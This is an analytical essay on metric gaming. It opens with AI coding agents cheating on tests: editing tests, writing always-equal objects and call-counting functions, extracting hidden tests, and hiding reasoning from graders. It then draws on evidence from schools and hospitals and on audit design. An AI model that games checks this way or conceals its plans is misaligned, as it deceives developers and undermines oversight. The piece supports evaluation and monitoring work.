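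The hidden tests missed some shortcuts in this study too. In 150 attempts where the agent couldn't edit the tests, it took a shortcut and still passed the hidden tests. When Jiang and colleagues used their detector as a penalty in training, the detector stayed accurate and cheating fell sharply. This supports the view that training on a test doesn't always make it less accurate.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

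*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes the uncertainty about whether a passing solution is honest by changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so any pass means that the agent took a shortcut.

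Zhong and colleagues made two versions of each task. In the "one-off" version, they changed the expected result of one test. In the "conflicting" version, they added a test that contradicted an existing one, so no ordinary program could pass both. They used 103 problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. The researchers told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found one that was wrong.

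GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others technically followed the instruction but found another way to pass, such as writing an object that equals any text it is compared with, or a function that counts how many times the test has called it and changes its answer accordingly.

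These rates depended heavily on the set-up. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting contest problems under looser instructions and on 1% under the strictest. Letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help cut its cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%. Developers should therefore measure a model's cheating rate in the set-up they intend to use.

Zhong and colleagues also tried hiding the tests completely. Successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks because they had lost useful feedback. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but not from cheating in other ways. *EvilGenie* shows the agent most of the tests and hides the rest, which is a reasonable compromise because the agent gets feedback and the developer keeps an independent check.

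An AI model wrote the altered tests for the impossible tasks, and some of these tests turned out to be passable. Zhong and colleagues ran each SWE-bench test with the original correct fix and with no fix, and removed the 8.8% of one-off tests and 3.4% of conflicting tests that passed in either case. They couldn't do this for the contest problems, which had no standard solutions. Gabor and colleagues point out that an agent that corrects a wrong test may be doing what a sensible programmer would want, even if it broke an instruction. Since the tasks have no honest solution, the results don't show how often an agent would cheat on a task it could solve.

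These tasks are still a good way to test other detectors, because the researcher knows that every pass is a cheat. AI judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on the contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case, the judge accepted an agent's explanation that it had made its code match the faulty test to keep the program compatible with older versions. These results are a reason to doubt that the excellent results for AI judges in *EvilGenie* would carry over to larger programs.

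### Three time horizons for one model

A secondary check for cheating can also change a headline result by a large factor. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). Its three estimates of the model's time horizon differed greatly depending on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

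| Attempts with cheating count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. An earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore look weaker than Mythos Preview or far ahead of it, depending on how it is scored.

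None of the three methods is neutral. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do a task that it might have managed honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for answers it took from the test environment. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which makes the interval so wide. The Decoder notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so a few verdicts about cheating can change the estimate a lot.

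Even the lowest figure depends on how well the check works, because any cheating METR missed counts as success. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

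Hidden tests are no longer held out if an agent can find them. GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The developer therefore has to keep tests where neither the agent nor the code it submits can reach them. Even a held-out check is weaker if the model recognises it as a test, because the model can behave well only during the test. OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

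### Keeping the model's reasoning away from graders

A developer can also hold back a source of evidence. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act or answer. During reinforcement learning, automated graders (often AI models) score the results, and these scores become the reward. OpenAI aims to avoid grading the chain of thought, so that training puts no direct pressure on what the model writes there.

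Suppose a coding model writes that it can't fix a bug and will return the expected values instead, and then does so. A grader that reads both the reasoning and the code will give a low score. Training could raise that score by removing the cheating or just the sentence that admits to it, and removing the sentence may be easier. If the grader sees only the code, training doesn't reward the model for hiding its plan, and a separate monitor can still read the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes this argument and observes that the reasoning may then reveal things that training discourages in the model's answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

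The practice is meant to preserve monitorability, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. Monitorability matters more as developers take on more duties to show that training is safe, because readable reasoning is one of the few kinds of evidence about why a model acted as it did. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

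METR lists this restraint among the practices that made it more confident in OpenAI's ability to catch serious problems. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI's monitoring detected this. METR says it could become more worried if it saw much less misbehaviour from future models, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

Keeping the reasoning separate has proved difficult in practice. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen chains of thought during part of the training of several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini, though not GPT-5.5. It found no clear reduction in monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would damage monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly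 agrees with OpenAI's analysis, but it is an outside opinion informed by discussions with OpenAI staff, not a separate experiment.

Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed fewer of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after noticing the earlier error.

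These accidents suggest that developers should test the separation directly. A developer could place a distinctive, harmless phrase in some chains of thought and check automatically that it never appears in the text graders receive. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Those evaluations should reveal a large loss of monitorability, but checking the graders' input would find a leak before it did measurable damage.

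## Checking whether gaming has moved: evidence from schools and hospitals

Schools and hospitals have worked to targets for much longer than AI developers have, and researchers have spent decades checking whether the reported improvements were real. A guardrail that hasn't moved is often hard to interpret. Suppose a hospital cuts its average stay from six days to five, and its readmission rate stays at 15%. The shorter stays may have done no harm. Or the rate may miss the harm, because patients who went home too early returned to other hospitals and this one counts only its own readmissions. Or staff may be gaming the rate by keeping returning patients under observation without formally admitting them.

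An audit measure, which tracks the same quality but carries no reward or penalty, helps separate these explanations. Suppose a regulator surveys 1,000 randomly chosen patients before the change and another 1,000 after it, phoning each patient a month after they leave to ask whether they have been back to any hospital.

| What happened | Readmission rate | Patients who say they went back | Where the extra patients went |
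|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 15% → 15% | 18% → 18% | No extra patients |
| Insensitive guardrail | 15% → 15% | 18% → 24% | Other hospitals |
| Gamed guardrail | 15% → 15% | 18% → 24% | The same hospital, under observation |

A rise of six points is more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the total is the same whether the guardrail is insensitive or gamed, so to tell which, the regulator has to find out where the patients went or how the two measures behaved in the past. If the measures used to rise and fall together, and stopped when managers' jobs began to depend on readmissions, gaming is the likelier explanation. If they never moved together, the guardrail was insensitive from the start.

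The audit measure can also miss harm. If the harm is slower recovery at home, neither the readmission rate nor the survey will show it.

### Test scores in Kentucky and Texas

American schools have a national audit measure, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). It tests a sample of pupils in each state, gives each pupil only some of the questions, and has no consequences for pupils or teachers. Many states run their own tests and reward or penalise schools for the results. Here the audit checks the headline metric itself, but the reasoning is the same. If pupils have become better readers, scores should rise on both tests.

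Kentucky was an early case. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, 1998) examined whether large gains on the state test reflected real learning. Fourth graders' reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on that test between 1992 and 1994, while their NAEP scores hardly changed. Teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) had attributed the initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

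The audit measure may itself need checking. Kentucky's reading scores on NAEP, a test without high stakes, rose between 1994 and 1998, but the exclusion of pupils with disabilities cast doubt on the gain. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher resolved this by comparing excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state's own high-stakes reading test. The gain was as large as first reported.

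In Texas, pupils had to pass the state test to graduate, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils. The state published the questions each year, and the next year's questions closely resembled them. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared gains on this test with gains on NAEP. To put both on the same scale, they divided each change in the average score by the standard deviation of scores.

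Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth graders' reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 standard deviations on the state test and 0.13 on NAEP. Pupils of colour gained as much as 0.49 on the state test and 0.15 on NAEP. Texas clearly outpaced the rest of the country on NAEP only in fourth-grade maths, and even there scores rose much more on the state test. By 1998 the gap between white and black pupils was about half as large on the state test as on NAEP, where it had widened slightly.

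Factors other than coaching could also explain the difference. The tests may have covered different material, and in maths the NAEP gains were for 1992–96 while the state gains were for 1994–98. Pupils may try less hard on a test that doesn't count, though Klein and colleagues argue that this should affect every year about equally and so not bias the gains. Some pupils were near the top of the state test's range, which could have narrowed the racial gap artificially but would have made the state test's gains smaller. There is also evidence that Texas was excluding more pupils with disabilities and holding back more pupils, which would have inflated its NAEP gains as well.

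Another RAND report that year praised Texas's progress on NAEP. The two reports mostly address different questions, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* presents them as in direct conflict. Texas pupils could have done well compared with similar pupils elsewhere while the state test exaggerated how fast they were improving.

A smaller study had made Klein and colleagues suspicious. In it, about 2,000 fifth graders at 20 Texas schools took the state test and, a few weeks later, three other tests with no stakes.

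| Pair of tests | Correlation across pupils | Correlation across schools |
|---|---|---|
| No-stakes maths and no-stakes science (multiple choice) | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| State maths and no-stakes maths | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| State maths and state reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Correlations between tests usually get stronger when researchers compare school averages, as happened with the no-stakes tests, because much of the noise in individual scores cancels out. But a school's average on the state maths test was almost uncorrelated with its average on the other maths test. One would expect this if pupils within a school kept roughly the same ranking on both tests while schools differed in how much they coached for one of them. The sample is only twenty schools, and the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.02 runs from about −0.43 to 0.46, but this whole interval is still below the one around 0.78. Klein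 and colleagues did not choose the schools to represent Texas and are reluctant to generalise from them.

### Chicago's two tests

Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2002), a study of Chicago, had a stronger design because it included several years of data on individual pupils from before the stakes rose. From 1996–97, pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a grade. Schools where fewer than 15% of pupils met national norms in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs. By comparing Chicago with other large Midwestern cities, Jacob estimated that the policy raised scores by about 0.35 standard deviations in maths and 0.25 in reading.

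Pupils also took a state test that played no part in the policy. Their scores on that test were already rising before the policy and rose no faster after it, except perhaps in the eighth grade. After allowing for earlier trends and comparing Chicago with other urban districts in Illinois, Jacob found that the policy had, if anything, a slightly negative effect on state scores. In the journal version, Jacob (2005) limits the finding of no improvement to younger pupils.

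An audit measure is most useful if it has never carried stakes, and the state test had carried them before 1996. Newspapers then compared schools by their state results, the state put low-scoring schools on a watch list, and Chicago paid little attention to the Iowa test. Some of the earlier rise in state scores may therefore have been inflation, which would make it a poor guide to what would have happened without the new policy.

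Answers to individual questions provide evidence that doesn't depend on the state test. In maths, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on questions about basic skills and 1.7 points on questions about more complex skills, such as estimation and problem-solving. In reading, pupils improved about equally on every type of question, but by 6.7 points on the last fifth of the test and only 3.6 points on the first fifth. Jacob attributes the larger gain at the end to effort, since pupils who used to give up now kept going, which raises a school's score without showing that anyone reads better.

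Some gaming also moved outside the test. The share of pupils in special education, whose scores often didn't count, rose from 11.6% to 13.9%. Attention also shifted to maths and reading, where gains were two to four times as large as in science and social studies, which didn't count either. Scores in science and social studies still rose.

### Correlation and inflation

Recent data show a smaller average gap between state tests and NAEP than Texas had in the 1990s. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared 628 two-year changes on state tests with those on NAEP between 2009 and 2024. State scores rose faster than NAEP scores, by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years. At that rate the gap would be 0.10 after four years, compared with 0.18 for white fourth graders' reading in Texas. The gap could reflect score inflation, or a closer match between state tests and what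 schools in the state teach.

A gap of 0.05 is hard to detect in any one state because NAEP's typical error over two years for a single state, grade and subject is nearly as large. A state auditing its own test needs to combine several grades, subjects and years to distinguish an average amount of inflation from chance.

Some critics doubt that high stakes inflate scores at all. *Source of Lake Wobegon* regards the evidence as thin and points to cheating by educators instead. However, Jacob cites an estimate that cheating explained very little of the gain in Chicago. The Manhattan Institute found a strong correlation between the results of high-stakes and low-stakes tests in two states and seven school districts. In Florida, the correlation was also very strong for yearly gains.

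But a correlation can't reveal inflation that affects every school equally. If coaching adds ten points to every school's average, the schools stay in the same order and the correlation doesn't change. After allowing for errors in both tests, reardon and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between state and NAEP trends, yet state scores rose faster than NAEP scores. Anyone comparing a guardrail with an audit measure therefore needs to check the average difference between them as well as the correlation.

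### England's four-hour target

In England, the government set a target for patients to spend no more than four hours in a hospital's accident and emergency (A&E) department. From 2001 it published star ratings for NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and ambulance services, and managers of trusts that performed poorly risked losing their jobs. The share of A&E patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004.

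Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, compare official figures with patient surveys. Officially, 96% of patients spent less than four hours in A&E in 2004/05, but only 77% of those surveyed said they had. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so waits probably did get shorter, though hospitals overstated how short they were. Patients may have misremembered their waits, which could explain some of the gap.

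Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of how hospitals met the target. Some cancelled operations and brought in extra staff during the weeks when the government measured waits. Some made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. This made the A&E record look good, but those ambulances couldn't answer other calls. The King's Fund, a health think tank, cites a later analysis that found that 66% of patients admitted to a ward from A&E were admitted in the last ten minutes before the deadline. Of all A&E patients, 21% left in those ten minutes.

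Other targets had similar problems. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but the share of calls each service classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Investigators found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

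Nobody audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real. They also saw no easy alternative to targets. In a later debate, Bevan argued in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009) that targets had brought real improvements in care.

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, tested for side effects of the four-hour target with data from all 155 hospital trusts in England. In an earlier version of the paper, they divided the possible side effects into less effort on unmeasured work and gaming of the measure itself. They found that waits fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of any of the predicted side effects.

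*Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, a 2018 working paper by Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, used the unusual number of patients leaving just before four hours to estimate how long those patients would have waited without the target. The target shortened affected patients' waits by about 19 minutes. It also distorted medical decisions, as doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people to wards. Yet deaths among affected patients fell by about 14%, and the evidence suggested that this was due to shorter waits rather than the extra admissions.

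These findings can both be true. Bevan and Hood show that gaming happened in particular places, while Kelman and Friedman looked for a pattern across the country. Suppose one trust in ten made some other service 5% worse. The national average for that service would fall by only 0.5%. If changes in the service normally varied between trusts with a standard deviation of 8%, the average for 155 trusts would have a standard error of about 0.64%, so the harm would be too small to distinguish from normal variation. Comparing trusts also can't reveal gaming that all of them do to the same extent, and routine hospital data may leave out ambulances queuing in the car park.

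The evidence also comes from different periods. Much of Bevan and Hood's evidence is from the first years of the target, when hospitals had to improve quickly and could prepare for short periods of measurement. By 2006, many hospitals may have found ways to treat patients faster all year.

Deaths are the best evidence about the target's overall effect because they matter most and are hard to misreport. But a fall in deaths among A&E patients doesn't rule out harm to other patients, such as those waiting for an ambulance or an eye appointment, if hospitals neglected them to meet the target.

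### Readmission penalties in the United States

In the United States, hospital readmissions began as a guardrail and became a target. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, usually pays a hospital a fixed amount per stay, which rewards sending patients home early. Since October 2012 it has also cut payments to hospitals where more patients than expected are readmitted within 30 days. At first the penalties covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. A patient who comes back but is kept under observation counts as an outpatient, so the stay isn't a readmission.

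In a 2016 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Zuckerman and colleagues looked for this kind of relabelling at 3,387 hospitals.

| Medicare patients within 30 days of leaving, 2007 to 2015 | Penalised conditions | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted | 21.5% → 17.8% | 15.3% → 13.1% |
| Kept under observation | 2.6% → 4.7% | 2.5% → 4.2% |

Readmissions fell by 1.5 percentage points more for the penalised conditions than for the others, but observation stays rose by only 0.4 points more. If the other conditions are a fair comparison, relabelling readmissions as observation stays explains at most about a quarter of the extra fall. Readmissions did not fall significantly more at hospitals where observation stays grew more.

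The comparison is less convincing if hospitals changed how they handled all returning patients. Wadhera and colleagues, writing in the *BMJ* in 2019, counted every return to hospital after treatment for a penalised condition, including emergency visits that didn't lead to a stay. Total returns rose slightly between 2012 and 2015, because emergency visits and observation stays together grew by more than readmissions fell. This shows that the readmission rate made the improvement look larger than it was. It doesn't prove harm, since some of those patients may have received suitable care without needing to be admitted.

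The dispute over deaths is more serious. Wadhera and colleagues, writing in *JAMA* in 2018, analyzed about eight million Medicare hospital stays between 2005 and 2015, divided into four periods. The share of heart failure patients who died within 30 days of leaving hospital was rising before the penalties, by 0.27 percentage points between the first two periods. It rose by 0.49 points after Congress passed the penalties in 2010 and by another 0.52 after they took effect. Deaths after pneumonia also rose faster than before, but deaths after heart attacks did not. Most of the increase was among people who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning away patients who needed a bed.

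Khera and colleagues used similar Medicare data in *JAMA Network Open* the same year but followed the trend month by month. They too found that deaths after heart failure were rising, but the rate of increase did not change when the government announced the penalties or when it introduced them. Wadhera and colleagues found that the rise accelerated, and the disagreement depends partly on how each team modelled the earlier trend. But when Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths within 45 days of admission, which includes deaths in hospital, they found no significant increase linked to the penalties. Some of the apparent harm may therefore have been a change in where people died.

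If turning patients away was killing people, deaths should have risen most at the hospitals that cut readmissions most. Dharmarajan and colleagues tested this in *JAMA* in 2017 and found a weak relationship in the opposite direction. Hospitals where readmissions fell faster tended to have slightly better trends in deaths. This is evidence against large, widespread harm, though improvements on both measures at well-run hospitals could mask a smaller harm from the penalties.

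Even the fall in readmissions is in doubt. Medicare adjusts each hospital's rate for how sick its patients are, using the diagnoses on its claims. Around the time the penalties were being prepared, a change in electronic forms let hospitals list more diagnoses. Patients then looked sicker on paper, and the adjusted rate fell without any change in care. Ody and colleagues estimated in *Health Affairs* in 2019 that accounting for this cut the measured decline by 48%. They concluded that the penalties either had no effect on readmissions or reduced them across the whole system by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested.

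### When gaming moves and when it doesn't

Gaming was easiest where the people under pressure also kept the records. English ambulance services decided which calls counted as life-threatening and reported their own response times. American doctors decide whether to admit a returning patient or keep them under observation. Even if each of these decisions is medically correct, the overall pattern can shift toward the choice that avoids the penalty. NAEP scores are harder to influence because outsiders choose the schools and no teacher gains from a higher score.

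Spare capacity also mattered. The eye hospital had a limited number of appointments, so more new patients meant fewer follow-ups. Texas teachers had a fixed school day, so time spent practising for the state test left less for other subjects. In A&E, extra staff brought in for one week of measurement only moved the shortage to another week, but permanent staff could have shortened waits without taking time from anyone else. This may partly explain why later studies of the four-hour target are more favourable.

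As the multi-task model suggests, displacement is also less of a problem when improving the measured quality also improves the others. Faster treatment in A&E can save lives, which is probably why deaths fell even though doctors were working to a deadline. Practising arithmetic helps less with estimating an answer or interpreting a chart, and Chicago's gains on those questions were small.

The effect of rewarding a guardrail is harder to judge from these cases. Follow-up eye appointments had no target, and the hospital neglected them. Readmissions had a penalty, and hospitals paid attention to them, but some of the apparent improvement came from changes in record-keeping. Rewarding a guardrail can therefore prevent neglect of what it measures while making the measure less reliable. A regulator that does this should start an independent audit before the reward takes effect, because a baseline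 unaffected by the reward can't be measured afterwards.

### Applying this to trained models

These cases don't show how quickly or how severely a trained model would game a guardrail. A gap of 0.05 standard deviations every two years reflects how teachers behave, and teachers have limited time and other reasons to do the job well. Bevan and Hood describe a London hospital trust that twice reported its own poor transplant results and suspended the operations before the government acted. A model has no such professional ethic unless its training has produced one. Training also tries new behaviors far faster than a school, which might change its timetable once a year.

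Some human exploits also have no close equivalent among AI agents. A school can move low-scoring students into special education. A coding agent can't do that with its failures, though it might mark difficult tasks as out of scope. Control over records is a closer parallel. An agent that writes the log used to calculate its guardrail metric is like an ambulance service that reports its own response times, so the developer should collect the log separately.

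AI developers have one large advantage over the researchers who studied Chicago and Medicare. Those researchers had to guess what would have happened without the policy, and much of their disagreement is about that guess. A developer can train several copies of a model from the same starting point, include the guardrail in the reward for only half of them, and compare the two groups on a held-out check.

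## Protecting guardrails from being gamed

Some guardrails have to carry rewards or penalties, as the readmission rate does for American hospitals, so their designers need ways to make them harder to game. Manheim discusses keeping a measure secret, choosing it at random, using several measures, and choosing the measure after people have acted. Designers can also replace measures regularly and have someone with no stake in the result do the measuring. All of these methods have drawbacks, usually that they cost money, provide less useful feedback or seem less fair.

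### Secrecy

People can't aim at a measure they don't know about. If they understand the goal, they will work on whatever they think might count, which is roughly what the designer wants. Exams work this way, because pupils know the subject but not the questions. If pupils didn't know the subject either, they would have no reason to study.

Secret measures leak, however, because every bonus or rejected launch gives people a clue, and they compare notes. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* describes research by Steven Levitt and Brian Jacob on how teachers may cheat when the stakes rise, including by getting copies of exams before test day. Manheim therefore thinks secret measures work better if the designer changes each one after a single use. A designer can check for leaks by mixing new questions with old ones of equal difficulty. If a model gets 92% of 500 old questions right but 85% of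 500 new ones, the gap is about 3.5 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Secrecy can also be unfair. Someone who loses a bonus because of an unknown measure can't prepare for it or challenge it, and the law sometimes requires transparency. But transparency is unfair too, because people who pursue the real goal lose out to people who chase the number. That is a good reason to hide which cases will be checked, but a poor reason to hide what counts as good work. It is best to hide as little as possible. A hospital regulator, for example, can publish the qualities it inspects and how it grades them, and hide only which patients' records it will read.

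The remaining objection to a secret measure is that a team told only that it failed doesn't know what to fix. One remedy is to use public scores for practice and private ones for decisions. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) recommends this mix for platforms where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Its evidence comes from a mathematical model, simulations and a small image-recognition experiment, not from a working platform. The objection has little force when the secret measure is a held-out check on an AI model, because the model isn't meant to learn from the check.

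### When uncertain weights reduce gaming

A milder form of secrecy is to disclose the measures but not how much each will count. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) gives the example of the U.S. News law school ranking, which published its weights. Law schools cut full-time enrollment to raise their median admission-test scores, and created make-work jobs for their graduates to improve employment figures.

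In their model, a worker does two tasks and the employer can measure both. One task takes the worker λ times as much effort as the other, but only the worker knows which one. The employer wants effort on both. If both tasks pay the same published rate, the worker does only the easier one. The employer can't pay more for the harder task without knowing which it is. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't help either, because the worker will be tempted by the one that pays more for their easier task.

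The employer can instead commit to a coin flip that decides, after the work is done, which task earns the full rate β and which earns only a fraction k of it. A worker who neglects one task might find that it was the one that paid. Someone who dislikes risk will insure against this by doing some of both. When the worker does some of each, the difference between the two efforts is

gap = ln[(λ − k) / (1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)]

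where r is the worker's aversion to risk. The gap shrinks as r rises, and it shrinks as λ approaches 1. The table shows the results when the harder task costs 10% more effort, β is 1, and only the task that wins the coin flip pays anything (k = 0).

| Aversion to risk (r) | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 53% | 47% |

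The drawback is that the employer has to pay the worker more to accept the risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that published weights are better if the employer knows which task is harder, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough for uncertain weights to make them do both tasks, or if the employer gains too little from balanced effort to justify the cost. When balance is valuable enough, uncertain weights are better in three situations: the worker only slightly prefers one task, so a little uncertainty is enough; the worker is very risk-averse and the measures contain little noise; or the noise in the two measures is small or highly correlated. Paying for both tasks equally lets good luck on one offset bad luck on the other. Uncertain weights give up some of that benefit, but the loss is small when there is little noise or the luck is shared.

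Randomly weighting the measures relies on risk aversion to work, and a typical AI training algorithm has none because it maximises average reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of several measures and the developer draws the weights at random, the algorithm will on average push the model in the same direction as if the weights were fixed at their averages. Random weights that would make a worried employee attend to every measure may therefore have no effect on a model. Random audits can still help with a model, because they change the average payoff.

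### Three audits for ten qualities

A company hires a contractor whose work has ten important qualities, and it can afford to audit three of them each month. The contractor saves $1,000 by neglecting any one quality for a month. An audit always detects neglect.

If the company announces which three qualities it will audit, a penalty of just over $1,000 per failure protects those three, but no penalty protects the other seven. If it picks three at random, each quality has a 30% chance of an audit and the average cost of neglecting it is 0.3 times the penalty, so a penalty above $3,333 makes neglecting any of the ten unprofitable, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

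The company has to charge for each failed audit separately. If it charged a single penalty no matter how many audits the contractor failed, the contractor would save $10,000 by neglecting all ten qualities, so the penalty would have to exceed $10,000.

Often the company can't set a penalty that high, because the contract limits it or the contractor would leave. The company might then do better to publish a shorter list and pick three from it at random.

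| Largest penalty per failure | Qualities protected, three announced | Qualities protected, three of ten at random | Longest published list it can protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0 | 0 | None |
| $2,000 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| $3,000 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| $4,000 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

With a $2,000 limit, random audits of all ten qualities fail completely because neglecting a quality costs only $600 on average. If the list has only five qualities, each has a 60% chance of being audited, which raises the average cost to $1,200.

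Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses the deterrence of speeding to explain when schools should announce what a test will cover. A few police cars at unknown places on a long road may deter no one, but drivers slow down where they know the police are waiting. Lazear argues that people who find the desired behaviour hard need concentrated incentives, so pupils who struggle to learn should know exactly what the test requires. Similarly, in the contractor example with the $2,000 limit, a contractor who saves $500 by neglecting a quality would maintain all ten under random audits, but one who saves $1,000 would maintain none.

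An auditor can also concentrate its audits in certain periods. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that irregular periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy for reducing crime. The company could audit six qualities in a randomly chosen half of the months and none in the others, and tell the contractor at the start of each month whether it will audit. That would protect all ten qualities half of the time, with the same number of audits. But people can also game announced periods. *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (Figlio, 2005) found that schools punished low-performing pupils more harshly than high-performing ones, and that the difference grew substantially during testing periods, apparently to keep weak pupils from taking the test.

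Higher penalties also make false alarms more harmful, as they do in training. If audits wrongly fail good work 5% of the time, random auditing needs a penalty of about $3,500, and an honest contractor loses about $530 a month to false alarms. With three announced audits, the loss is about $160. In their model, Kim, Choi and colleagues similarly find that harmful gaming continues if sanctions are below one level, and that sanctions above another level discourage useful cooperation. They also show that small changes in sanctions can sometimes make many participants leave.

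### Choosing the measure afterwards

The employer can also wait to see the results before deciding how much each task counts. Ederer and colleagues find that this serves the employer at least as well as the coin flip. The more a worker concentrates on one task, the less likely the employer is to pay the higher rate for that task. The worker therefore spreads effort more evenly across tasks and bears less risk.

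Workers may not trust an employer who can choose the formula that pays them least after the work is done. Manheim suggests letting an uninvolved third party choose instead, and only by dropping or reweighting measures on a list that everyone has seen. Knowing that a gamed measure may lose its weight gives people a reason not to game it. However, people get feedback late, so they have less chance to correct their work.

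A reviewer with no stake in the launch could reasonably pick two extra measures from a published list of twenty after the team has finished its work, provided the reviewer picks them before seeing their results. This is consistent with the earlier advice to set guardrails and tolerances before an experiment, which keeps a product team from choosing guardrails it already knows have passed.

### Diversification and rotation

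Using several measures reduces the pressure to neglect what a single measure leaves out. Manheim argues that even crude measures of the missing qualities can help. But every new measure is another thing to check for gaming, and in schools, more tests leave less time for teaching.

The new measures should also have different weaknesses from the old ones. Ratings by fellow programmers, for example, won't reward fast but sloppy work the way a count of finished tasks does. People can game these ratings by being charming, but that won't help their code pass a test suite.

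Rotation limits how long people have to learn a measure's weaknesses. It works only if the new version is substantially different, which the yearly test questions in Texas were not. A fixed pool of questions also becomes familiar with use. If a tester draws 50 questions at random from a pool of 500 for each round, about 65% of the pool will have appeared after ten rounds.

Rotation makes scores harder to compare over time. When scores fall after a change of test, the new test may be harder, or the old scores may have been inflated. A comparison group can help separate the two explanations. Imagine that scores fall by 8 points at schools whose funding depended on the old test and by 3 points at similar schools whose funding did not. The 3-point drop probably reflects a harder test, and the 5-point difference between the groups is an estimate of the inflation.

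### Separate ownership of measurement

None of these protections helps much if the people under pressure can change the data. The teachers in Chicago Booth's account could alter pupils' answers after the test, so keeping the test secret would not have stopped them. An AI agent that writes its own log could falsify it in the same way. A developer can have one team train the model and another write and run the checks, with separate access to the files.

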